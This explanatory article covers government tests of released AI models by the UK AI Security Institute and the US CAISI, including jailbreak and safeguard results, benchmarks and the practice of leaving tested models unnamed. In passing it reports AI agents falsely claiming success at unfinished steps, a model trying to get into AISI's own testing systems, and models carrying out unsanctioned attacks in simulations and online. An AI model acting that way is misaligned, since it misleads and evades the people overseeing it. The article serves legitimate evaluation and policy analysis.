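# Government tests of AI models already on the market

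## What are government AI testing institutes, and why test a model after its release?

A government AI testing institute is a public body that measures what AI models can do, how people might misuse them and how well the protections against misuse work. The first opened in late 2023, and a year later ten of them belonged to an international network. The institutes do some of their testing before a company releases a model, with the company's cooperation. They also run post-release tests, which evaluate models that the public can already use or download. The best-known post-release tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

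### The two institutes and their names

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the British institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Governments at the summit agreed that powerful AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. On its first anniversary, the institute described its job as giving those governments measurements of such dangers.

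AISI's early agenda was broad. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous systems and effects on society. In one early experiment, a model gave career advice to invented teenagers. When a teenager liked French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. On 14 February 2025 the institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. Its publications since then focus more on cyberattacks, safeguards and the control of autonomous systems, though it has also continued to study persuasion and what chatbots tell voters.

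The American body has had three names. The United States announced it as the US AI Safety Institute at the same summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, according to the wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. In late 2024, it and the British institute jointly tested two models before their release, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST.

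The centre's current official name, its third, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed from a presidential order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. In it he told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the legal definition stayed the same. By October the centre was using the new name to co-sign guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The name appears again in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November. The centre's web page still uses both names, with CAISSI in the heading and CAISI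 in older news items. Its evaluations of Chinese models from September 2025 to July 2026 carry the name CAISI.

Its purpose has also changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In a presentation that March, NIST (2026) added support for the adoption of American AI abroad. CAISI therefore has the job of helping American models succeed as well as comparing them with Chinese ones. This is a good reason to look closely at which tasks and rival models it picked for a comparison, though it does not make any score wrong.

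### Whether they can compel access

Neither institute claims the power to make a developer hand over a model. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was "not a regulator" and was not responsible for a model's release. In November 2024 the government was planning to put the institute on a statutory footing, which AISI called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. In September 2025 AISI still described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

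CAISI also tests models by agreement with their developers. In 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing both before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An executive order Trump signed in June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The section on frontier models in the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in the lead rather than CAISI, and lists NIST among those they consult. When Lutnick created CAISI, the advocacy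 group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it but warned that lawmakers still had to ensure it had enough resources and authority.

Lacking this power matters much less for tests after release, because an institute can open an account like any other customer or download the model. But a customer's access is more limited than a developer's.

### A broken program: the basic terms

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an AI model to fix a program that applies the same discount twice. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer set during training. If the model is closed-weight, the file stays on computers run by the developer or a licensed partner, and the owner sends in the faulty code and gets an answer back. If it is open-weight, the developer has published the file, so the owner can download it, run it on any machine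 that is powerful enough, and alter it by training it further.

If a model only replies with text, the owner has to paste in the correction and see whether it works. A scaffold is software that lets the model do this itself by opening the shop's files, running the program, reading the error message and trying again. A model working through a scaffold is an agent. NIST, NSA and CISA define the term similarly, as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools and some discretion in using them. The same model may fail at the repair in a chat window but manage it inside a good scaffold, so a test score always reflects both the model and the scaffold.

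To score how well a model repairs software, testers might collect two hundred broken programs, write an automatic check for each and count how many the model fixes. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and testers can use it to compare models because each model is given the same tasks. Some benchmarks are public, while others are kept private so that a model can't have learned the answers in training. CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks in its first evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including some it had built with universities and other agencies.

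AISI also uses slower methods. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or break its protections. In an uplift study, testers measure how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine.

A model that can repair the shop's program can often find weak points in it too, and somebody else might ask the model to break in and copy the customers' card details. Safeguards are meant to prevent this. Developers train the model to refuse such requests and place other safeguards around it, such as a filter on incoming requests or monitoring of accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model, perhaps by presenting the request as a scene in a story, so that it answers what it was trained to refuse. Anyone running a downloaded copy can also leave out the filters and try to train the refusals away.

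### What changes on the day of release

Before release, testers depend on the developer, who decides whether to give them access to the model, which version they get and for how long. But the developer can still act on their findings by strengthening the model's refusals, adding a filter or withholding the model.

After a model's release, an institute can choose when to test it, examine the version the public actually has, and return a year later with a harder test. What the developer can still do at that point depends on whether the model's weights have been published. The developer of a closed-weight model can patch its safeguards, bar certain users or withdraw it from service. Once weights are published, the developer can take down the download page and release a safer successor, but every saved copy will keep working. Findings about such a model are therefore useful mainly to the people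 who use it or are affected by it.

Some Chinese developers now leave a gap between opening a model to users and publishing its weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot AI had opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July that year, with the weights due by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and wrote up the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before the weights were published. This was a post-release test by the usual definition, since the public was already using the model, but Moonshot could still have withheld the weights if the results were bad.

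### Reasons for testing late

With many models there is no earlier chance. The developers that AISI and CAISI name as partners are Western companies, and the institutes generally meet a Chinese model when everyone else does. American policy has made these models a priority all the same. In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House directed CAISI to do research on frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, as summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST describes the wider assignment as covering:

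- the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems
- the adoption of foreign AI systems
- the state of international competition in AI
- security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence that could come with the use of adversaries' systems.

CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025 in response to the plan. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because it could test what was already public.

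Testing methods also improve after a model's release. AISI says that when it began, the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". By early 2026 the institute had built two simulated computer networks and was having models attempt complete attacks on them, a test it could not have run on 2023 models when they were new. AISI has also found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers allow it more computing power, so an old score may be too low.

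Institutes also test released models to track trends, which no single test can show. In AISI's first months, its researchers compared language models from 2021 to 2023 on the same 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The question set was small, and answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory, but the improvement was clear. CAISI similarly compares new Chinese models with earlier leading models from China and the United States, as in NIST's report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

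Tests of released models also help buyers and defenders. A company choosing between two models on sale wants to know which one an attacker can more easily turn against it. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. AISI shares work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced models. For a hospital's security team, a model that criminals can already download matters more than one that has not been released.

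Testing a model after release is still no substitute for testing it earlier, because a criminal can use a dangerous open-weight model from its first day, and the evaluation may come weeks later. AISI said in 2024 that it could not test every released model and chose which ones to test by estimated risk, based partly on the computing power used in training and partly on how accessible the model would be. It also withholds some results as too sensitive to publish, and it never certifies a model as safe. The lack of a published government test is therefore not evidence that a model is safe or dangerous.

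### The main published tests

AISI and CAISI account for most of the entries below. Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, within its Information-technology Promotion Agency. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) covers the institute's evaluation of GLM-5.3.

| Date | Tester | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | AISI | Five models in public use, unnamed |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 for comparison |
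| Early 2026 | AISI | Seven large language models, on two simulated networks |
| April 2026 (published 1 May) | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June or July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Leading open-weight and closed-weight models, among them GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 |
| Between August and October 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 |
| 30 October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 |

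## What did the UK find in 2024 when it tested five models in public use?

AISI published its first test results on 20 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. The tests covered five large language models already in public use. Most of the models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as human experts, and the best solved more than half of a set of hacking puzzles written for school pupils. AISI tried two models on programming jobs of more than four hours, and neither finished any. Every model whose safeguards AISI reported on answered harmful questions after a simple jailbreak.

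AISI tested the models in April. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) calls this a baseline exercise, meaning a set of results to compare later models with. AISI did not name the models, and referred to them as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It published only some of its results, and not every test covered all five models.

### Hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player has to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. To get it, they must first complete a task such as writing a script or sending the right queries to a server. Because the flag is fixed, a computer can mark the answer without anyone having to judge it.

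AISI tested the models on 83 public puzzles from a contest for high school students, 12 public puzzles from a contest for university students, and 10 private puzzles that experts had written for AISI. A scaffold let the models run Python code, type commands and edit files. For the harder puzzles, it also gave them specialist software of the kind human players use. Each model had three attempts at each puzzle, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

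The most capable models solved more than half of the school-level puzzles. They sometimes reverse engineered a file in the university-level ones, but made no progress on any other type of problem at that level. Cryptography was the hardest subject overall.

AISI used the private puzzles to check whether the models had been trained on the public ones. The models did about as well on both sets, and AISI concluded that leaked answers were unlikely to explain the scores. But there were only ten private puzzles, so each one counted for ten percentage points of the score. The check would probably catch a model that had memorised most of the public answers, but could easily miss one that had memorised a few. AISI also acknowledged that puzzles made for teaching may not cover the skills that matter most in a real attack.

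### Chemistry and biology questions

AISI put more than 600 unpublished, expert-written questions to all five models. Some covered textbook biology. Others covered advanced biology and chemistry, and answering them took knowledge of particular papers or laboratory experience. Still others were about automating biology with lab robots or outsourcing it. Questions written as if by a novice often contained a misconception that the model had to identify, while those written as if by an expert used jargon or covered niche topics.

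All the questions were open-ended. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that AISI prefers this format to multiple choice because a model can reach the right option just by ruling out the wrong ones, and because real users don't supply a list of options. The answers are typically 100 to 400 words long.

For comparison, people with PhDs or relevant work experience answered the same kinds of question. They could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each chemistry and automation question, and eleven split the advanced biology questions between them. The models answered every question five times, and AISI averaged the results.

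Most models performed about as well as the experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave partial answers more often than the experts did. Purple beat the experts on advanced biology questions that asked for ideas, where it suggested specific versions of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The models were worse than the experts at writing code for lab robots, and sometimes made up function names.

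Matching the experts is a lower standard than it sounds, because the experts got many of these questions wrong. On the question sets in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which may differ from those of May 2024, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The score of a comparison group of two or three people also depends heavily on who they are and how hard they try. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when they paid a bonus for each correct answer, some people typed a brief wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. If that happens often, the human score drops and the models look better than they are.

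### How reliable was the automated grader?

The five models answered each of the 600 questions five times, producing 15,000 answers, far too many for experts to mark by hand. AISI therefore had another language model grade them as correct, partially correct or incorrect. It then compared the grader's marks with those of human experts on answers it had not used to tune the grader.

The grader made the worst kind of mistake, marking as correct an answer that the humans had marked as incorrect, less than 1% of the time. It disagreed with them more about which answers deserved a partial mark. AISI reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 between the grader and the humans, compared with 0.8 between the humans themselves.

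Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* is:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of answers the two graders agree on, and Pe is the share they would agree on by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two graders each mark 50% of answers correct, 30% partially correct and 20% incorrect (invented proportions). If they assigned those marks at random, they would still agree on 38% of the answers (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). They would have to agree on about 70% for a kappa of 0.52, and on about 88% for a kappa of 0.8. By a common convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which uses this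 convention, calls the categories arbitrary.

The weak agreement probably doesn't invalidate the main finding, because the grader rarely marked a wrong answer as right. But I would not rely on the result for Yellow.

 It rests on partial marks, which are exactly where the grader and the humans disagreed.

AISI kept tuning the grader after the exercise. By September 2024, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.52 because they use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which suits ordered grades. They also have experts mark about 50 answers per question set when a new model is much stronger than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, because a grader that marks a weak model's answers accurately may not do so for a strong one's. A year later, *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues,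 2025) still described automated graders as having mixed reliability and possible systematic biases, and proposed a statistical method for checking them.

### Working without supervision

AISI tested Purple, Blue and Green as agents, mostly on software tasks, which it sorted by how long a skilled engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a problem on a Linux machine, take less than an hour. Long ones, such as building a web app, take more than four hours and sometimes up to 20. Most tasks came from two public collections, and AISI added one short and one long task of its own.

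An attempt ended when the agent finished or reached the limit on how many tokens it could read and produce. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. The limit was 300,000 tokens for a short task and 10 million for a long one.

Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks. They completed none of the long ones in five runs of each version, though some runs reached the early milestones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and AISI did not test it on the long ones. The agents often failed short tasks because of small mistakes such as syntax errors. On long tasks they made good plans but didn't test their work enough or correct early mistakes, and they sometimes reported success at a step they had not completed.

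AISI checked its scaffold by running it on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. It scored 25%, while the best scaffold at the time scored 32% and the one ranked just below AISI's scored 24%. AISI's scaffold was therefore good for the time, but a better one might have got more out of the same models.

### Safeguards, with and without an attack

The safeguards results cover Red, Purple, Blue and Green. AISI asked these models harmful questions from a public benchmark, HarmBench, and from a private set about information that hardly anyone needs for a harmless purpose. It asked the questions plainly, then again using a different jailbreak for each model. The jailbreaks needed only the access that any customer has. AISI tuned each jailbreak on a small group of questions and measured it on others, so that it could not succeed just by fitting the questions it was tuned on.

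Most models rarely complied without a jailbreak, although Green answered up to 28% of the private questions. With a jailbreak, every model complied at least once in five attempts for almost every question.

AISI scored both the first answer and the most compliant of five. The most compliant of five gives a higher figure because a model chooses its words partly at random, and may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. If a model has a 30% chance of answering on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of answering at least once in five. With a 10% chance per attempt, the figure is 41%. A model that always answers the same 30% of questions and always refuses the rest scores 30% on both measures.

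Someone who wants harmful information can ask again, so the best of five attempts is closer to what a persistent user would get. The first-answer figure is a better guide to how many requests succeed overall.

The same arithmetic applies to the hacking puzzles, which AISI counted as solved if a model succeeded at least once in three attempts. A puzzle that a model solves 30% of the time would count as solved about 66% of the time. An agent task with the same chance of success would score 30%, because AISI averaged those runs. This makes the models look better at hacking puzzles than at agent tasks even where their ability is the same.

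A jailbreak can also produce an answer that is compliant but useless. To test for this, AISI asked harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the jailbreak, and found that the jailbreak did not substantially reduce correctness. This evidence is indirect, because AISI had no answer key for the harmful questions. AISI concluded only that the models may give correct as well as compliant answers to them.

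### What the results could support

AISI wrote that its work gave no assurance that a model is "safe" or "unsafe". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the Computer Weekly article *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* that the results were a small portion of the approach the institute was developing.

The safeguards finding is the best supported of the four. One working jailbreak is enough to prove that a model has a weakness, and AISI found one for each of the four models with fairly little effort. The failure on long tasks is much less conclusive, since another scaffold or a larger token budget might have changed the result. The science results show what the models knew, and AISI described them as a test of knowledge retrieval. It was then running uplift studies to find out whether a person could do more in a laboratory with a model's help.

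AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that October, is more explicit about these limits. It says that automated tests don't mirror real use and that nobody should base strong claims on them alone.

The results were of little help to anyone choosing a model. AISI did not name the models, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that it was unknown whether AISI had tested the latest versions. The tests were more useful to the developers, because AISI sent each of them detailed findings on its own model.

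### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, published *Safety first?* on 17 May 2024, three days before the results came out. The paper therefore criticises AISI's general approach, and some of its points apply to the May tests better than others.

One complaint was that developers can easily game tests by training a model on the questions or choosing tests that suit it. AISI largely avoided this by choosing the tests itself and using private questions and puzzles, though most of the agent tasks were public. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) recommended that governments keep some of their test material confidential, as AISI had already done with much of its own.

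The institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another. Testing a model already in public use reduces this risk. But developers keep changing their models after release, and because AISI didn't name the models or their versions, outsiders couldn't tell how long a result stayed valid.

A deeper objection was that safety is not a property of a model on its own. A test of GPT-4 reveals very little about the safety of an app built on it, which depends on who uses the app and for what. AISI largely agreed, writing in its progress report that many risks come from deploying a model in a particular context. The objection is weaker for the misuse AISI was testing, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack can go straight to the model. It is stronger for harms such as unfair treatment of minorities, which the published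 results did not cover.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that AISI depended on companies' goodwill. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it had asked for. The models tested in May were already public, but ordinary customer access doesn't let testers inspect the training data or switch off the safeguards. By October, AISI was asking for a version of each model without trained refusals, and for the ability to train it further.

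Finally, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing is "only meaningful" if the law lets a regulator keep a product off the market. The May exercise didn't meet that condition, since AISI could neither block nor withdraw a model. But the institute's later work suggests that the claim was too strong. In July, it ranked three ways for governments to use such tests by how workable they were at the time. Exploring risks to inform policy came first, investigating a particular model or company second, and licensing last. The May exercise was of the first kind. Thirteen of the 16 experts the institute had interviewed also agreed with AISI's own disclaimer that tests can show a model is unsafe but can't prove it safe.

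### How far models have since overtaken these results

By 2025, according to AISI, the best models were scoring up to 60% higher than the human experts on its open-ended science questions. AISI also had some evidence on whether such knowledge helps people in practice, which it could not answer in May 2024. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In other studies, novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

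Models have similarly improved at software tasks. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed AISI's tasks of an hour or more, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40% of them, though this is an easier standard than the four-hour tasks of May 2024. In spring 2026 AISI reported that a second model had completed one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish, two years after the best models had struggled with puzzles for university students. Some developers' safeguards now take much more effort to break, but as of December 2025 AISI had found a way past those of every system it had tested.

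## Why are some tested models left unnamed?

The one direct reason AISI has given for leaving out names, in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is that it wants to show trends without comparing models or companies. It gave no reason for using colours in place of model names in May 2024, and AISI and CAISI gave none for leaving the American models unnamed in their July 2026 report on Kimi K3. Other reasons are plausible, but readers have to infer them from how the institutes work. Without names, outsiders can't use the results to choose a model, repeat the test or check later whether a finding still holds.

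### How the institutes hide names

In May 2024 each model kept the same colour in every chart, so readers could see that Green, the weakest of three models on software tasks, was also the model that most readily answered harmful questions without a jailbreak.

The Trends Report, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, withholds more. AISI writes in the appendix, "We do not label specific models or companies." Many of the charts plot scores by release date, with a line tracking the best result so far. One chart compares the safeguards of a "Model A" and a "Model B", and a chart about persuasion uses the same letters without indicating whether they refer to the same models. Companies announce release dates, so readers can use them as clues to a model's name. But AISI tested later versions of some models released before 2025, so a reader could guess the right name but the wrong version.

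In the Kimi K3 report, AISI and CAISI named the two Chinese models but grouped together the American models they were compared with. NIST calls this group "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and gives its average scores.

### The same institutes also name models

AISI was naming models well before the Trends Report. It published evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 by name in late 2024. In 2026 AISI did the same for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also named both sides when it compared Chinese and American models in July, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

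A single post can name the models behind some results but not others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, quotes GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview by name, but attributes the most striking incident, an attempt to get into AISI's own testing systems, only to "the model tested".

CAISI names the Chinese models it evaluates, and often the American ones it compares them with. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, has a table of scores for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI and AISI left out the names of the American models in their Kimi K3 report, published 15 days later.

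The unnamed group seems to have been different from the three American models in CAISI's table. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, the highest score in the table was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview. The unnamed group averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so at least one of its models must have scored that high or higher. The test set-up may have changed slightly, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4%, but that rise is small compared with the gap. The group therefore probably included at least one newer model.

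### The case for leaving names out

One reason AISI gives for leaving models unnamed in its Trends Report is that the report was meant to illustrate trends, "not to benchmark or compare specific models or developers". A good argument for this, though not one AISI makes, is that the institute sometimes tested a model before release, or with different safeguards from the public version, so a ranking by name could have scored products that nobody could buy. The argument is much weaker for the May 2024 tests, because all five models were in public use.

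In February 2024 AISI said it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and that it would restrict the publication of proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It didn't say whether that restriction covered model names, though it might if a company had granted access on confidential terms.

The institute may leave models unnamed to keep companies cooperating, though this is an inference. The government's founding paper for the institute, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), proposed that companies share information voluntarily and that the institute act as a "trusted intermediary". A company embarrassed by a published result might stop cooperating.

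Even after a model's release, AISI often wants more access than a customer gets. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute can switch off developers' cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner. It could therefore risk losing that access by naming a model, even one already on sale. In 2026, AISI named models in its posts and still got this access, though the developers may have agreed to those posts beforehand.

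**Some names may be withheld so that developers can fix faults privately.** Sharing results privately is a stated practice, but its link to hiding names is inferred. In May 2024, AISI sent each developer the detailed results for its own model so that the developer could improve it. Until the Trends Report, AISI shared results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. When the report came out, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the work in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* as finding vulnerabilities with developers and fixing them before systems are widely used. This would be a reason to hide a name only until the fault is fixed.

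AISI may leave models unnamed to avoid helping attackers, though this reason is inferred. If it named the model with the weakest safeguards, attackers would know which one to target. Naming it would have made little difference in May 2024, because simple jailbreaks worked on every model whose safeguards AISI reported on. It would have helped attackers more by December 2025, when widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems but others took specialists many hours to break. However, naming the weak systems would also have warned customers away from them.

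### The case against

Leaving models unnamed most obviously hurts buyers. After the May 2024 results, TechCentral.ie's *Popular LLMs are insecure, UK AI Safety Institute warns* (2024) described how hard it was for technology chiefs to choose models when they were unsure of the suppliers' safeguards. It cited a survey by the software company Splunk in which 93% of security leaders said their companies had deployed generative AI. More than a third of those using it had put no safeguards of their own in place.

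These buyers could still learn from the anonymous results that they shouldn't rely on any model's refusals and should add their own filters. The Trends Report was less useful to them because the systems differed so much. A hospital choosing between two suppliers would want to know which one's safeguards held out for hours and which one's failed in minutes.

Hidden names also prevent other researchers from repeating a test. Much of the May 2024 exercise used public material, including most of the hacking puzzles and one set of harmful questions. AISI had also released its testing software, so a university could have rerun those parts if it had known which models to use. In its GLM-5.2 report, by contrast, CAISI states where it downloaded the model, which compressed version it ran and whose recommended settings it used. It also reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published, to check its installation.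 Another laboratory could repeat the public benchmarks and challenge CAISI's figures.

#### Does the finding about Green still apply?

The hardest problem is working out later whether an old result still applies to a model in use. Suppose a company still runs a customer-service tool that it built on a commercial model in early 2024. Its staff read that Green answered up to 28% of AISI's private harmful questions without a jailbreak, and wonder whether their tool would too.

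An organisation first has to find out whether its model is the one AISI called Green. AISI said only that "major labs" had released the five models it tested. Journalists were guessing too. Tech.eu quoted the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who doubted that AISI had tested GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra, but ruling out those two would still leave Green unidentified.

Even if the developer confirms that the model is Green, the company still needs to know which version AISI tested and what has changed since. The 28% figure may now be too high if the developer, which received AISI's findings, trained the model to refuse more requests, or too low if a later update made it more compliant. If Green was open-weight and the company runs a copy it saved at the time of the test, the model hasn't changed and the result should still be a good guide. AISI didn't say whether Green's weights were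 public.

The company could test its tool again, but it couldn't repeat the measurement that produced the 28%, because the test questions are private. It also can't follow Green's progress in the Trends Report, which no longer uses the colour names.

Besides the model's name, AISI would have to publish its version, the test date and the safeguards that were switched on. With those details, a company using the model could at least tell whether it was running the system AISI tested.

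Anonymity also makes it harder to hold developers to account. The founding paper said governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations", and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised "visible proof" of its commitment to responsible AI development. The public can see that AISI tests models, but not which developers ignored the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. Such powers could weaken the case for anonymity, because AISI would depend less on companies' goodwill.

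### Does it mislead to name Chinese models and hide American ones?

Hiding a name doesn't change a score, but averaging several hidden models can change the impression a reader gets. CAISI's 8 July table shows how. These are the scores on CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles:

| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 65.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% |

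If CAISI had published only an American average, it would have been 61.5%, about 22 percentage points ahead of GLM-5.2. The named scores show that Opus 4.8 was only 9 points ahead. Readers of the Kimi K3 report can't make this kind of comparison for the American group.

The grouping also encourages people to compare countries instead of products. Shen (2026) pointed out that the American models were unnamed, but the headline, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, still compared one Chinese model with "US rivals". The article names Kimi K3 and reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. It has no matching result for the American models because the testers had switched off the filters that customers normally face.

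Some evidence counts against a deliberate policy of protecting American companies. CAISI had named three American models that month, and AISI had named both sides in a comparison that used the same simulated network as the Kimi K3 tests. In May 2024, AISI had withheld the names of all five models it tested. A wish to keep secret which American models are good at hacking is also a weak explanation, since both institutes had already published such results by name. Whatever the reason, the Kimi K3 report gives readers less information about the American models. The institutes could have reduced this problem by publishing a separate score for each American model, even without the names.

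### Could the institutes delay the names instead?

Software security has a long-established compromise called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details, including the product and version. The security firm NCC Group follows a similar approach, and its *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025) commits it to giving suppliers all the information they need to fix a flaw.

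AISI supports applying some of this to AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre said that programmes paying outsiders to report ways past safeguards could be useful. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* makes a more ambitious proposal for an independent clearinghouse to assess reported jailbreaks, inform the affected companies and coordinate publication. Users and the wider public would also be told when this is safe.

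AISI's agents misbehaved online during a test in July 2026. AISI told GitHub, the software platform involved, before publishing its account, and then named two models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Governments don't always disclose software flaws either. The National Cyber Security Centre keeps a flaw secret if the UK could gain an advantage from knowing about it, according to IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. I have seen no evidence that AISI withholds model names for this reason.

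The comparison with software works best for the safeguards of closed-weight models, which the developer can repair. Even for these models, the institute should set a deadline instead of waiting for a complete repair, which may never come because a developer can block one jailbreak and leave others open.

Delaying the release of a model's name makes less sense when the model is open-weight, because a fix wouldn't reach saved copies, and prompt naming at least warns users. This could justify naming Chinese open-weight models sooner than American closed-weight ones, but it doesn't explain the Kimi K3 report. That report gave scores for the hacking ability of unnamed American models, and hacking ability isn't a fault that a developer can quickly patch.

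AISI's post on its May 2024 tests still identifies the models only by colour. AISI could have used the colours at first and added the names and versions six months later. That would have given the developers time to respond and then let users of the model labelled Green check whether the result applied to them.

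## What did the US evaluation of DeepSeek find in 2025?

CAISI named all seven models in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, by a wide margin in software engineering and hacking but a narrow one in general knowledge. A small American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. DeepSeek's models were also much easier to hijack and jailbreak. The size of several of these gaps depends on which American model CAISI compared with DeepSeek's.

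DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a free model that rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). CAISI tested R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1, released in August. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called CAISI's report the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

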